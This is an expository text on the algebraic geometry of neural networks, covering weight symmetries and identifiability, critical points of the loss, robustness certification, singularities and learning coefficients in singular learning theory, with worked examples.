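With a nonlinear activation function σ, most ways of mixing the neurons in a layer change the function the network computes, because σ(a + b) generally differs from σ(a) + σ(b). Rescaling a neuron's weights can still preserve the function if σ turns a factor on its input into a factor on its output. For σ(z) = zʳ, multiplying a neuron's input weights by λ multiplies its activation by λʳ, and dividing its output weights by λʳ cancels this change.

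The squaring network shows why the degree has to be high enough. If its two neurons cube their inputs instead, the output is a cubic polynomial in x₁ and x₂ with four coefficients. At the weights that give x₁³ + x₂³, the Jacobian has rank 4, so the generic fibre has dimension 6 − 4 = 2. Rescaling the two neurons accounts for both dimensions, so there is no additional free parameter like t. Marchetti and colleagues report that Finkel and colleagues (2024) and Shahverdi and colleagues (2025) proved that reordering and rescaling account for the generic fibre in deep networks too, once the degree is sufficiently high.

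Lightning attention is attention without the softmax step. If the input vectors are x₁, …, x_N, the output at position i is the sum over j of

(Kx_j · Qx_i) Vx_j,

where Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices. Each term multiplies three linear functions of the input, so the layer is cubic. Q and K affect it only through the product KᵀQ, so we can replace Q by TQ and K by (T⁻¹)ᵀK for any invertible T. With four-dimensional inputs and two-dimensional queries and keys, KᵀQ is a 4 × 4 matrix of rank at most 2, as in a linear network with a bottleneck. The 16 weights in Q and K then have only 12 degrees of freedom between them, and a single coordinate of a query vector has no meaning of its own.

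We can also multiply all the scores by a constant and divide V by the same constant. Ordinary attention, in its basic form, allows the same mixing of queries and keys but not this rescaling, because the output of softmax is not proportional to the scores. Marchetti and colleagues report that Henry and colleagues (2025) studied the fibres of lightning attention and found that its neuromanifolds behave much like those of convolutional networks. In convolutional networks with polynomial activations, rescaling is again the main way to change the weights without changing the function.

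Fibres can also show which changes to the input leave a network's output unchanged. Transforming the input by a matrix T has the same effect as replacing the first weight matrix W by WT, so T leaves the output unchanged for every input exactly when the original and new weights lie in the same fibre. Swapping the two inputs of the multiplying network turns its hidden weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The second neuron's weights only change sign, and squaring removes the sign, so we know from the weights alone that the order of the inputs doesn't affect the output.

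The loss is the same everywhere in a fibre, so the data can't determine where in it training ends. The starting weights have a lasting influence on this. For a ReLU neuron with input weights w, including its bias, and output weights v, scaling w up and v down by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. As a result, gradient descent with very small steps preserves |w|² − |v|². Marchetti and colleagues call such quantities dynamical invariants. Weight decay gradually removes this difference, but without weight decay, the relative size of a neuron's input and output weights depends partly on how the network was initialised.

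### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

The piecewise-linear network from the tropical section,

f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(x + y − 1),

has a symmetry that is easy to miss. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), we can reverse all three neurons if we add x + y − (x + y − 1), which is just 1. So

f(x, y) = 1 + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−y) − ReLU(1 − x − y).

Each neuron is now on where it used to be off. If we describe the first neuron as a detector of positive x, we have to describe its replacement as a detector of negative x, even though the two networks compute the same function. This symmetry depends on x, y and −(x + y) happening to cancel. If the third neuron were ReLU(x + 0.9y − 1), reversing the neurons would leave a term 0.1y that an added constant can't cancel.

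Other hidden symmetries need no coincidence. Suppose a layer has activations a₁ and a₂, which are never negative, and the next layer contains

h₁ = ReLU(a₁ + 2a₂ + 1), h₂ = ReLU(2a₁ + a₂ + 1).

Both neurons are on for every input, so they behave like units of a linear network and we can mix them. If one output of the network uses h₁ and another uses h₂, we can replace h₁ by

h₁ + ½h₂ = ReLU(2a₁ + 2.5a₂ + 1.5)

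and subtract ½h₂ again at the first output. This freedom persists when we change the weights slightly, because the neurons stay on.

With a single output, such a network is larger than necessary, because one neuron could replace the pair. But Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that with at least two outputs, the weights can have this freedom even when removing any neuron would make the function impossible to compute.

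The proof compares dimensions. Two always-on neurons are mixed by a 2 × 2 matrix, and two of its four entries only rescale the neurons, so the functions that allow this mixing form a set two dimensions smaller than the neuromanifold. Removing a neuron from the architecture lowers the dimension by at least three, so the smaller architectures can't produce all of these functions. The construction requires at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer and at least four in the last hidden layer.

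Even the order in which a network carries out its steps may not be a property of the function. Grillo and Montúfar give one function with several sets of weights, including

ReLU(ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(y) − 1) − ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) − 1)

and

−ReLU(ReLU(y + 1) − ReLU(2y − x + 1) − 1).

Both expressions are zero outside a wedge with its tip at (1, 0), and the function has three creases, which all start at that point. The crease along y = 0 comes from the first layer in the first expression and from the second layer in the second. The crease along x = 2y + 1 comes from the second layer in the first expression and from the first layer in the second. A researcher studying either network could correctly report which layer produces which crease, but the report would describe that network's mechanism, not the function. The ambiguity arises because the first expression has exceptional weights, which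 make the boundaries of three neurons meet at (1, 0). Grillo and Montúfar show that, for generic weights, the function determines which of two boundaries belongs to the earlier layer wherever one bends across the other.

### What the identifiability theorem proves

Grillo and Montúfar's main theorem is that every ReLU architecture with at least two neurons in its input layer and in each hidden layer has a nonempty open set of identifiable weights. Weights are identifiable if any other weights in the same architecture that compute the same function differ from them only by reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors. Because the set is open, any small enough change to weights in it gives weights that are also in it. Earlier theorems required layers that never get wider from input to output, or hidden layers at least as wide as the input.

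The dimension of the neuromanifold is therefore the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. For example, the architecture of f has three hidden neurons and 13 weights if we include a constant at each neuron and at the output, so the dimension is 10. The weights of f are not identifiable, but that doesn't affect the dimension, which depends on the largest rank the Jacobian can reach.

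The proof builds on Rolnick and Kording's 2020 procedure for recovering a network from its creases. A later neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary, so the pattern of bends shows which layer each neuron belongs to. The directions of the creases and the changes of slope across them give the weights. The procedure works if every neuron's boundary crosses the boundary of every neuron in the next layer and no later layer hides a crease by switching off entirely. It leaves open a possible reversal of neurons in the last hidden layer, like the one in f, but generic weights rule out the cancellation that the reversal needs.

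Grillo and Montúfar then construct weights that meet these conditions in any architecture of the required width. They give the first layer nearly parallel boundaries that don't meet inside a chosen region, and keep at least one neuron on throughout that region. For the next layer, they choose a boundary that crosses all the first layer's boundaries and place the boundaries of that layer's neurons close to it. They repeat this layer by layer. Small changes to the weights preserve the crossings, so the set is open. Finally, they exclude any function that exceptional weights can also compute. Those weights form a set of lower dimension, so they can't compute all the functions in the neuromanifold.

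"Most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, not to settings of the weights. An open set can be a tiny part of the space, and Grillo and Montúfar leave open how large this one is. The weights with always-on neurons also form an open set in many of the same architectures, so neither identifiability nor its failure is the generic case. In polynomial networks, by contrast, if one generic setting of the weights is identifiable, all generic settings are. For a trained ReLU network, we would have to check the conditions on its weights, and the theorem gives no reason to think that training favours weights that meet them.

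The theorem also assumes that we know the function on every possible input. A neuron that is on for every example in a dataset behaves linearly on that dataset, even if some unusual input would switch it off. Many more sets of weights may therefore give the same outputs on the available data than on every possible input.

The question remains open for architectures with a layer of one neuron. Everything after such a layer depends on a single number, so the boundaries of later neurons are parallel pieces that can't cross, and the method relies on crossings. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of these architectures have no identifiable weights. They also conjecture that every architecture has some weights for which only finitely many others compute the same function, apart from reordering and rescaling.

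### Recovering weights from a rational function

Identifiability doesn't by itself provide a practical way to find the weights. For one kind of network, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Grosdos, Robeva and Zubkov (2025), in *Algebraic Geometry of Rational Neural Networks*, study networks with the activation function σ(z) = 1/z and no added constants. With one hidden layer of m neurons, each output has the form

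b₁/ℓ₁ + b₂/ℓ₂ + … + b_m/ℓ_m,

where ℓⱼ is the weighted sum of the inputs at neuron j and bⱼ is its output weight. Over a common denominator, this becomes P/Q with Q = ℓ₁ℓ₂…ℓ_m. The first-layer weights are therefore the coefficients of the linear factors of Q, and once we have the factors, the output weights solve a system of linear equations.

For example, suppose the function is 2x/(x² − y²). The denominator factors as (x + y)(x − y), so we need b₁ and b₂ with

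b₁(x − y) + b₂(x + y) = 2x.

The solution is b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the network computes 1/(x + y) + 1/(x − y). If the denominator doesn't factor into linear forms, or the linear equations have no solution, no network of this shape computes the function.

The difficult step is factoring when there are more inputs. Grosdos and colleagues work through the denominator

Q = x₁³ − x₁x₂² − x₁x₂x₃ + x₂²x₃ − x₁x₃² + x₂x₃².

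One method is to write down the conditions for c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ to divide Q, which gives 54 polynomial equations in c₁, c₂ and c₃. A Gröbner basis reduces these to seven, and a further decomposition separates the three factors.

Their other method needs only a polynomial in one variable and some linear algebra. Since the coefficient of x₁³ is 1, we can look for factors of the form x₁ + ax₂ + cx₃. Setting x₃ = 0 leaves

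x₁³ − x₁x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂)x₁,

so the three values of a are 1, −1 and 0. Call the corresponding values of c c₁, c₂ and c₃, which are no longer the unknowns of the previous method. Comparing the coefficients of x₁²x₃, x₁x₂x₃ and x₂²x₃ gives

c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0, −c₁ + c₂ = −1, −c₃ = 1.

The solution is c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0 and c₃ = −1, so the factors are x₁ + x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₃. We then multiply the factors to check the coefficients we didn't use.

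With five or more hidden neurons, the polynomial in one variable has degree at least five and may have no solution in radicals, so we have to find its roots numerically. The largest hidden layer in the worked examples of Grosdos and colleagues has five neurons. That network has two inputs, one output and the denominator x₁⁵ − x₁x₂⁴ + x₂⁵, which has only one real linear factor, so no network with real weights has this denominator. The algorithms allow complex weights, so we have to check separately whether the weights they find are real.

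Finding equations for the whole neuromanifold is much harder than recovering one set of weights. For a network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, which has just 12 weights, direct elimination hadn't finished after several hours. A specialised program found 185 equations of degree 4, which define a set of the correct dimension, 10. For a network with layers of 2, 3, 2 and 1 neurons, a single equation defines the closure of the neuromanifold. Grosdos and colleagues showed that this equation has degree at least 5, but a ten-hour computation didn't find it.

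Dimensions alone are far easier to compute. Grosdos and colleagues calculated the Jacobian ranks of 722 architectures, with up to 30 weights and five layers, in nine hours. They used arithmetic modulo a large prime, which avoids rounding errors, and allowed ten seconds for each architecture. Unless the neuromanifold filled the available space, its dimension was one more than the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. The extra dimension appears because they record the numerator and denominator as a pair, so multiplying both by the same constant counts as a change.

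These algorithms start from the exact coefficients of P and Q, but someone studying a trained network usually has its outputs on particular inputs. Grosdos and colleagues also tried to learn the weights from such outputs. They sampled 1/(x + y) + 1/(x − y) on a 21 × 21 grid and trained a network with two hidden neurons from 1,000 random starts. If the loss reaches zero, the factors of the denominator force the first-layer weights to be multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1). Only about 1 per cent of the runs reached zero loss. About 20 per cent found at least one of the two lines where the function is infinite, and in most of the failures, output weights had shrunk to zero.

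## Solving exactly for minima and for distances to a decision boundary

We can't be sure that repeated runs of gradient descent have found every minimum of the loss, but we can in principle find them all using algebra. With polynomial activation functions and squared error, the loss and its partial derivatives are polynomials in the weights. Setting all the derivatives to zero gives a system of polynomial equations whose solutions are the critical points. These include the minima and also saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

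The smallest useful example is a linear network with one hidden unit, which computes vwx from the input x. We fit it to a single example with input 1 and target 1, and add a penalty on large weights:

(vw − 1)² + λ(v² + w²), with λ between 0 and 1.

The derivatives are zero when

w(vw − 1) + λv = 0 and v(vw − 1) + λw = 0.

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by w, then subtracting, gives v² = w². If v = w, then w = 0 or w² = 1 − λ. If v = −w, then w = 0 or w² = −(1 + λ), which no real weight satisfies. This gives five complex critical points, three of them real: a saddle at the origin and two minima that differ only in sign. Without the penalty, the minima would fill the whole curve vw = 1, because rescaling the weights doesn't change the function.

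### Two kinds of solver

When there are finitely many solutions, a Gröbner basis usually lets us solve for one unknown at a time, as in the first section.

Homotopy continuation works numerically. It starts from an easy system with known solutions, changes it gradually into the hard system, and follows each solution along the way, using Newton's method to correct small errors. Suppose the easy equation is x² − 1 = 0 and the hard one is x² + 1 = 0. The obvious mixture,

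(1 − t)(x² − 1) + t(x² + 1) = 0,

fails halfway, because both roots reach 0 at t = ½ and the solver can no longer tell them apart. Multiplying the easy equation by i avoids the collision. As t goes from 0 to 1, the two roots then make a quarter turn around the unit circle, from 1 to i and from −1 to −i, and never meet. In larger systems, a randomly chosen complex number almost always has the same effect.

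For the two cubic equations above, we could start from v³ = 1 and w³ = 1, which have nine solutions. Five of the nine paths lead to the critical points and the other four diverge to infinity. A computer can follow the paths in parallel, but their number grows with the product of the equations' degrees, and rounding errors can make the solver jump from one path to another. Either method needs extra steps when the solutions form a curve.

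### Every minimum of a very small ReLU network

Fukasaku and colleagues report that Mehta and colleagues (2022) used computational algebra to list all the solutions for deep linear networks. Fukasaku and colleagues attempted the same for a ReLU network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, using five data points. Their loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights.

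With the hidden neurons' weights fixed, finding the best output weights is an ordinary regression problem with an explicit solution. Substituting that solution leaves four unknowns, an input weight and a constant for each hidden neuron, and turns the loss into a ratio of polynomials. Each neuron is on or off at each data point, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. Within a case, every ReLU is either linear or zero, so a Gröbner basis can find where the derivatives vanish. Adding an unknown Y and the equation Yh = 1 excludes solutions at which a denominator h is zero. The last step discards any solution whose neurons don't match the case's on–off pattern.

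A minimum can also lie on the boundary between cases, where the loss has a kink and no gradient, so Fukasaku and colleagues solved for the critical points of the loss restricted to each boundary. One such system of equations led to a polynomial of degree 32 in one unknown, whose roots they found numerically. They then tested each candidate by comparing its loss with the loss at 20 random points 0.001 away.

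They report one curve of minima inside a case and eight isolated minima on boundaries. On the curve, both neurons are on for the same two data points and off for the other three. The neurons therefore behave like linear units on the data, and we can mix them as in a linear network. The penalty allows only rotations, so the two constants lie on a quarter of a circle. Every point on the curve gives the function max(0, 1.54x + 0.33), which one neuron could compute. A gradient descent run that ended there would have found a single point without showing that it belonged to a curve.

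However, four of the eight isolated points are not minima. At these points, one neuron has all its weights at zero, and the other outputs 0 at the data point x = 0.44, where the target is 1.02. Suppose we give the first neuron input weight ε, constant 0.17ε and output weight ε. It is then active only at that data point, where it adds 0.61ε² to the network's output. For small ε, the squared error falls by about 1.24ε², while the penalty rises by only 0.02ε² (with λ = 0.01, as the published coordinates imply). The random test probably missed this because most nearby points also change the other neuron. That change raises the loss in proportion to the distance from the isolated point, which outweighs a decrease proportional to the distance squared.

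The remaining four points are two solutions, each listed twice because swapping the neurons leaves the function unchanged. Their losses are about 1.33 and 1.95, compared with 2.28 on the curve. Training could therefore settle on a function that needs only one neuron, even though the network has two minima with lower loss.

The list may also be incomplete, because the equations impose one boundary at a time and a minimum where two boundaries cross may not satisfy them. For example, |x| + |y| has its minimum at the origin, but its slope along the line x = 0 is 1 or −1, never zero.

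A third hidden neuron would raise the number of cases to 32,768 and the number of unknowns to six. Fukasaku and colleagues consider computing even a single Gröbner basis of that size prohibitively difficult.

### Counting critical points in the space of functions

Counting functions instead of weights removes some of the redundancy. As Marchetti and colleagues explain, training with squared error amounts to looking for the point of the neuromanifold nearest to a target function. The nearest point is a critical point of the distance. At any critical point where the neuromanifold is smooth, the line to the target is perpendicular to the tangent space.

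The Euclidean distance degree of a variety is the number of complex critical points of the squared distance from a generic target to the variety's smooth part. For a circle it is 2, and the critical points are the nearest and farthest points. For an ellipse it is 4, although for some targets only two of the four are real. Stretching one axis turns a circle into an ellipse, so the count depends on how we measure distance, which the data determine in training.

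The linear network with a bottleneck in the previous section computes the 3 × 4 matrices of rank at most 2. The singular value decomposition writes a typical target as a sum of three perpendicular rank-one matrices, whose sizes are its singular values. Suppose the target has 5, 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Keeping any two of the three terms gives a critical point, so there are three:

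| Diagonal of the critical point | Distance to the target |
|---|---|
| 5, 3, 0 | 1 |
| 5, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 0, 3, 1 | 5 |

We can check the first point using the fact that small changes to the weights can't alter the last two entries of the matrix's third row. The matrix differs from the target only by a 1 in one of those entries, so the difference is perpendicular to every direction in which the matrix can move. This point is the only minimum, because from either of the others we can get closer to the target by gradually rotating the smallest term we kept towards the one we dropped. Correlated inputs change the distance but not the count, because we can absorb the correlations into the matrix without changing its rank.

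*On the Geometry and Optimization of Polynomial Convolutional Networks* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, 2025) proves an upper bound on the number of critical points of the training loss for convolutional networks with activation function zʳ, given a large generic dataset. For two layers with filters of length 2, the formula behind the bound gives 8r − 2, which is 14 for squaring (r = 2) and 22 for cubing (r = 3). The bound includes all complex critical points, so the number of minima that training could reach may be much smaller.

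### Certifying an input

The same calculation can show how much an input has to change before a classifier changes its answer. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) treats the decision boundary of a polynomial network as a variety and uses its Euclidean distance degree to measure how hard it is to certify a safe distance. It derives closed formulas for this degree in several architectures.

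The multiplying network from the first section gives a small example. Suppose it answers "yes" when x₁x₂ is greater than 1, so that the boundary is the hyperbola x₁x₂ = 1. For the input (3, 3), substituting x₂ = 1/x₁ and setting the derivative of the squared distance to zero gives

x₁⁴ − 3x₁³ + 3x₁ − 1 = (x₁² − 1)(x₁² − 3x₁ + 1) = 0.

All four solutions are real. The nearest are (2.62, 0.38) and (0.38, 2.62), at a distance of √7, or about 2.65, so any smaller change to the input leaves the answer unchanged. The point (1, 1) is farther away, at √8, or about 2.83. A method that found only (1, 1) would certify too large a radius, so a certificate of this kind needs every real critical point, or at least a proof that none of the missing ones is closer.

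The count rises steeply with depth. A general boundary of degree D in n variables has

D(1 + (D − 1) + (D − 1)² + … + (D − 1)ⁿ⁻¹)

critical points. For an MNIST image, with 784 pixels, one squaring or bilinear layer gives a boundary of degree 2 between any two classes, and so at most 1,568 critical points. That is manageable, because with the eigenvectors of the quadratic form as axes, the problem reduces to one equation in one unknown. Two such layers give degree 4, for which the formula yields about 10³⁷⁴. The boundary of a network is not a general one and may have far fewer critical points, which is why formulas for particular architectures are useful.

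### Spurious critical points

A critical point is spurious if the gradient with respect to the weights vanishes there even though a small move within the neuromanifold would reduce the loss. Without the penalty, the network that computes vwx has a spurious critical point at v = w = 0. Changing either weight alone leaves vw at 0, so both derivatives are zero. But as a function of m = vw, the loss is (m − 1)², which has a slope of −2 at m = 0.

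At most weights, the image of the Jacobian is the whole tangent space, so a zero gradient means that the function itself is a critical point of the loss. Where the Jacobian's rank drops, the gradient can be zero because the error is perpendicular to the Jacobian's smaller image, even if it is not perpendicular to the whole tangent space.

For the 3 × 4 target, we also get critical weights by keeping one of the three terms, or none, and setting the weights of every unused hidden unit to zero. This adds four functions, all spurious, to the three in the table. All four have rank below 2, so they are singularities of the neuromanifold, and a network with fewer hidden units could compute each of them.

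### Why smaller networks appear as singularities

In *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2026) study this connection for feedforward networks with polynomial activation functions. They define a subnetwork as a setting of the weights in which some hidden neurons have output weights of zero. The input weights of such a neuron don't affect the function, but they determine how it would change if the output weight moved away from zero, so different input weights give different directions of change at the same function. If there are more independent directions than the neuromanifold has dimensions, the neuromanifold has no ordinary tangent space at that function, and the function is a singular point of it.

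We can see this with a single neuron and σ(z) = z + z² + z³. The network vσ(wx) has coefficients

p = vw, q = vw², r = vw³,

which satisfy q² = pr. This equation describes a double cone, and the zero function is its tip. The cone has dimension 2, but at v = 0 the directions (w, w², w³) for different w span all three dimensions.

For the target x + 3x² + x³, with distance measured by the coefficients, the derivative with respect to w is zero at v = 0, and the derivative with respect to v is −2w(1 + 3w + w²). The weights v = 0, w ≈ −0.38 are therefore critical, although they give the zero function, which is a poor fit. The same happens for every target ax + bx² + cx³ with b² > 4ac, which is a large set. By contrast, a function at a smooth point of the cone is critical only for targets on a single line.

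Shahverdi and colleagues prove that subnetworks are also singular in deep networks if the layer widths meet certain conditions, at least one neuron remains in each layer, and the activation function has more nonzero coefficients than the neuromanifold has dimensions. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 79,400 weights, and its neuromanifold has the same number of dimensions for most polynomial activation functions of high enough degree. The theorem would then require a polynomial with more than 79,400 nonzero coefficients. Shahverdi and colleagues also prove that subnetworks contain critical points with positive probability over datasets, and offer this as a geometric explanation of why trained networks tend to discard neurons.

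Their results do not show that training stops at these points. They deliberately leave open whether the critical points are minima or saddles, and the one in the cone example is a saddle. Citing Chen and colleagues, they note that noise in training can make even saddles attract the weights. In linear networks, a penalty on the weights is enough, because it reduces every singular value by λ and sets any smaller than λ to zero. With λ = 4, the target with singular values 5, 3 and 1 leads to a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 1, which a network with one hidden unit could compute. Every other target with exactly one singular value above 4 also leads to a matrix of rank 1.

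Even without a penalty, a singular point can be the nearest point for many targets if it has the right shape. The curve y² = x³ has a cusp at the origin, which is the nearest point for every target (a, b) with b² ≤ −2a. A simple crossing of two smooth branches has no such effect, because the line from the crossing to the target would have to be perpendicular to both branches. Shahverdi and colleagues prove that the singularities of convolutional networks with activation function zʳ are of this milder kind. Apart from the zero function, none of these singularities is critical for a large generic dataset, so the proposed explanation for discarded neurons doesn't extend to these networks.

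Mathematicians have completely described the singularities of linear feedforward networks and of these convolutional networks, and all of them come from subnetworks. For other feedforward networks with polynomial activations, Shahverdi and colleagues prove only that many subnetworks are singular, not that every singularity comes from a subnetwork. They describe the general relation as conjectural. The theorems can't be extended to ReLU networks or transformers by approximating those networks with polynomials, because a small change to a variety can remove or create a singularity.

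## The learning coefficient: measuring how degenerate a minimum is

The loss w⁴ is flatter than w² around their shared minimum at w = 0, so more of the weights nearby are almost as good. If we allow an excess loss of 0.0001, w can be up to 0.01 from the minimum for w², but up to 0.1 for w⁴. Dividing the allowed excess by 16 shrinks the first range by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of only 2.

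The learning coefficient measures how fast this set of nearly optimal weights shrinks. It is the central quantity of Watanabe's singular learning theory. Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at w exceeds its minimum, averaged over the distribution that the data come from rather than over one training set. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights, within some bounded region, for which K(w) is less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

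V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, therefore describe λ as the number of bits needed to specify weights whose excess loss is half as large. If the region contains only the surroundings of one minimum, λ is the local learning coefficient of that minimum.

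### Some small losses

For the loss w₁² + … + w_d², the weights with K < ε fill a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. The same holds for any minimum where the loss curves upwards in all d directions, because close to the minimum, rotating and rescaling the axes turns the loss into this sum of squares.

With only two weights, u and v, there are already several other possibilities:

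| Loss | Where the loss is below ε | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| (u + v)² | A strip whose width is proportional to √ε | 1/2 | 1 |
| u⁴ + v² | A patch of roughly ε^(1/4) by ε^(1/2) | 3/4 | 1 |
| u²v² | A cross with arms along both axes | 1/2 | 2 |

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) use the first loss as an illustration in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the loss constrains only one direction. In simple cases like the first two losses, a direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, one in which it rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and one in which it stays constant adds nothing.

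The third loss belongs, up to a constant factor, to the linear network vwx from the previous section when the target is zero. In the square where u and v lie between −1 and 1, the area with u²v² < ε is exactly

4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

The logarithm appears because the arms get wider towards the crossing. The stretch of an arm from u = 0.01 to 0.02 has the same area as the stretch from 0.1 to 0.2, and more of these doublings fit into the arm as ε shrinks.

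### Blowing up a point

Another description of λ helps with more complicated losses. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) defines λ as the threshold for s below which the integral of K^(−s) is finite near the minimum. If K contains a factor u^k and a change of variables has multiplied the volume element by u^h, we have to integrate u^(h−ks), and the result is finite near zero exactly when s is less than (h + 1)/k. When K is a product of powers of the variables, each variable gives one such threshold. The smallest is λ, and m is the number of variables that give it. For u²v², both variables give ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

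A blow-up is a substitution that helps to bring other losses into this form. Take

K = (u² + v²)².

Substituting v = uv′ gives

K = u⁴(1 + v′²)², du dv = |u| du dv′.

The factor 1 + v′² is never zero, so it doesn't affect λ. We are left with k = 4 and h = 1, so λ = (1 + 1)/4 = ½. If we forgot the factor |u|, the Jacobian of the substitution, we would get ¼. The new variable v′ is the slope of the line from the origin to (u, v), so the substitution replaces the single point at the origin by a line of possible slopes. Steep slopes need the other substitution, u = u′v, which gives the same answer by symmetry. We can also check the result directly, because K < ε describes a disc of area π√ε.

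Sometimes one blow-up isn't enough. The loss

K = (u² − v³)²

is zero along a curve with a cusp at the origin. Three blow-ups in a row amount to substituting u = s³t and v = s²t, which gives

K = s¹² t⁴ (1 − t)², du dv = s⁴|t| ds dt.

The variable s gives (4 + 1)/12 = 5/12. The variable t gives (1 + 1)/4 = ½, and the factor 1 − t also gives ½. The remaining substitutions give nothing smaller, so λ = 5/12 at the cusp. Everywhere else on the curve, we can use u² − v³ itself as a coordinate, and the loss is its square, so λ = ½. All these weights have zero loss, but those near the cusp have more low-loss volume around them. For the whole curve, λ is 5/12, the smallest local value, because the part of the volume that shrinks most slowly eventually dominates.

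Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, in his theorem on the resolution of singularities, that such substitutions exist for every real analytic function that isn't constant. Near any zero of the function, a change of variables turns both the function and the Jacobian into products of powers of the new variables, each multiplied by a factor that is never zero. Away from the zeros, the change of variables is one-to-one. λ is therefore always a positive rational number. The resolution isn't unique, but every resolution gives the same λ because the volume doesn't depend on how we calculate it.

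### How λ enters Bayesian learning

Bayesian learning doesn't choose one setting of the weights. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all settings, and raises the probability of those that predict the data well. The result is the posterior. Let L_n(w) be the average loss on n training examples, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to

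Z = ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior and the integral covers the region. The free energy is −log Z, so a region with lower free energy has a larger share.

We can see roughly how this depends on λ. The factor exp(−nL_n) is close to its largest value only where the excess loss is below about 1/n. The volume of those weights is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Multiplying this by the largest value and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the region around a minimum w*:

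free energy = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

When every direction is curved, the second term is (d/2) log n, which is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between statistical models. This penalty is too large for a degenerate minimum.

Suppose a network has two minima. The simpler one has λ = 10, and the more accurate one has λ = 20 and a loss lower by 0.01 per example. We ignore the bounded terms and take m = 1 for both.

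| Examples n | Advantage of the accurate solution, 0.01n | Advantage of the simple solution, 10 log n | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69.1 | Simple |
| 5,000 | 50 | 85.2 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92.1 | Accurate |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99.0 | Accurate |

The preference changes at about 9,100 examples and is strong on either side. At 10,000 examples, the difference is 7.9, which already means odds of about 2,700 to 1. If the two losses were equal, the simple solution would remain preferred, by a margin that grew with the amount of data.

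The formula holds in the limit of large n, and n can need to be very large before it is accurate. For the loss u⁴ + 0.0001u², λ is ½ because the quadratic term is larger near zero. But it is larger only when |u| is below 0.01, where the loss is at most about 10⁻⁸, so the posterior behaves as if λ were ¼ until n reaches roughly a hundred million. Watanabe's theory also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) calls the extension beyond this case an open research direction.

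### Networks for which λ is known

If a network's output is a polynomial, we can find λ by replacing the average loss with the sum of the squared differences between the network's coefficients and the target's. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) shows that the mean squared error lies between two constant multiples of this sum, provided the inputs have a positive, continuous density on some region. Constant multiples don't change λ, so the error and the sum have the same λ. Since λ depends only on the ideal that the differences generate, we can also exchange them for simpler generators. For example, u and u + v² generate the same ideal as u and v², so the losses u² + (u + v²)² and u² + v⁴ both have λ = ¾.

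Deep linear networks are the main family for which there is a complete answer. Aoyagi's formula gives λ and m for any number of layers, any widths and any target that the network can compute. For the earlier network with a bottleneck, which has two hidden units and 14 weights and computes a 3 × 4 matrix, the answer depends on the rank of the target matrix:

| Rank of the target | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
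| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |

All three values are well below 7, half the number of weights. For rank 2, the neuromanifold has dimension 10, and λ is half of that. For rank 1, λ is the sum of two contributions. The 3 × 4 matrices of rank 1 form a set of dimension 6, which contributes 3. The other contribution comes from the one spare hidden unit, which in suitable coordinates adds |a|²|b|² to the loss, where a is a vector of three input weights and b a vector of two output weights. Making a small gives 3/2 and making b small gives 2/2, and the spare unit contributes the smaller value, 1.

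So λ depends on more than the architecture, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) emphasises. The same 14 weights have a lower λ when they fit a simpler target.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues list other models with exact results, including restricted Boltzmann machines, some Bayesian networks and factor analysis. Aoyagi also treats ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For general smooth activation functions, researchers have exact values only in special cases. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, gives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and compares calculating it to shopping on a budget. Suppose a network with one input, two swish neurons and one output has to learn the zero function. The two input weights give us a budget of 2, and the two output weights limit us to two items. The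 prices are the powers in the Taylor series of swish, which begins with z and z², and there is one item at each price. We can buy the first item for 1 and half of the second with the remaining 1. The bound is half the number of items bought, so 1½ items give λ ≤ ¾, compared with λ = 2 for a regular model with four weights.

The local value at any optimal setting of the weights is an upper bound on λ, because λ is the smallest of the local values. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) obtains such bounds by calculating the local value at points where the set of optimal weights is smooth. These bounds can exceed λ, as they do for the cusp, where the smooth points give ½ but the true value is 5/12.

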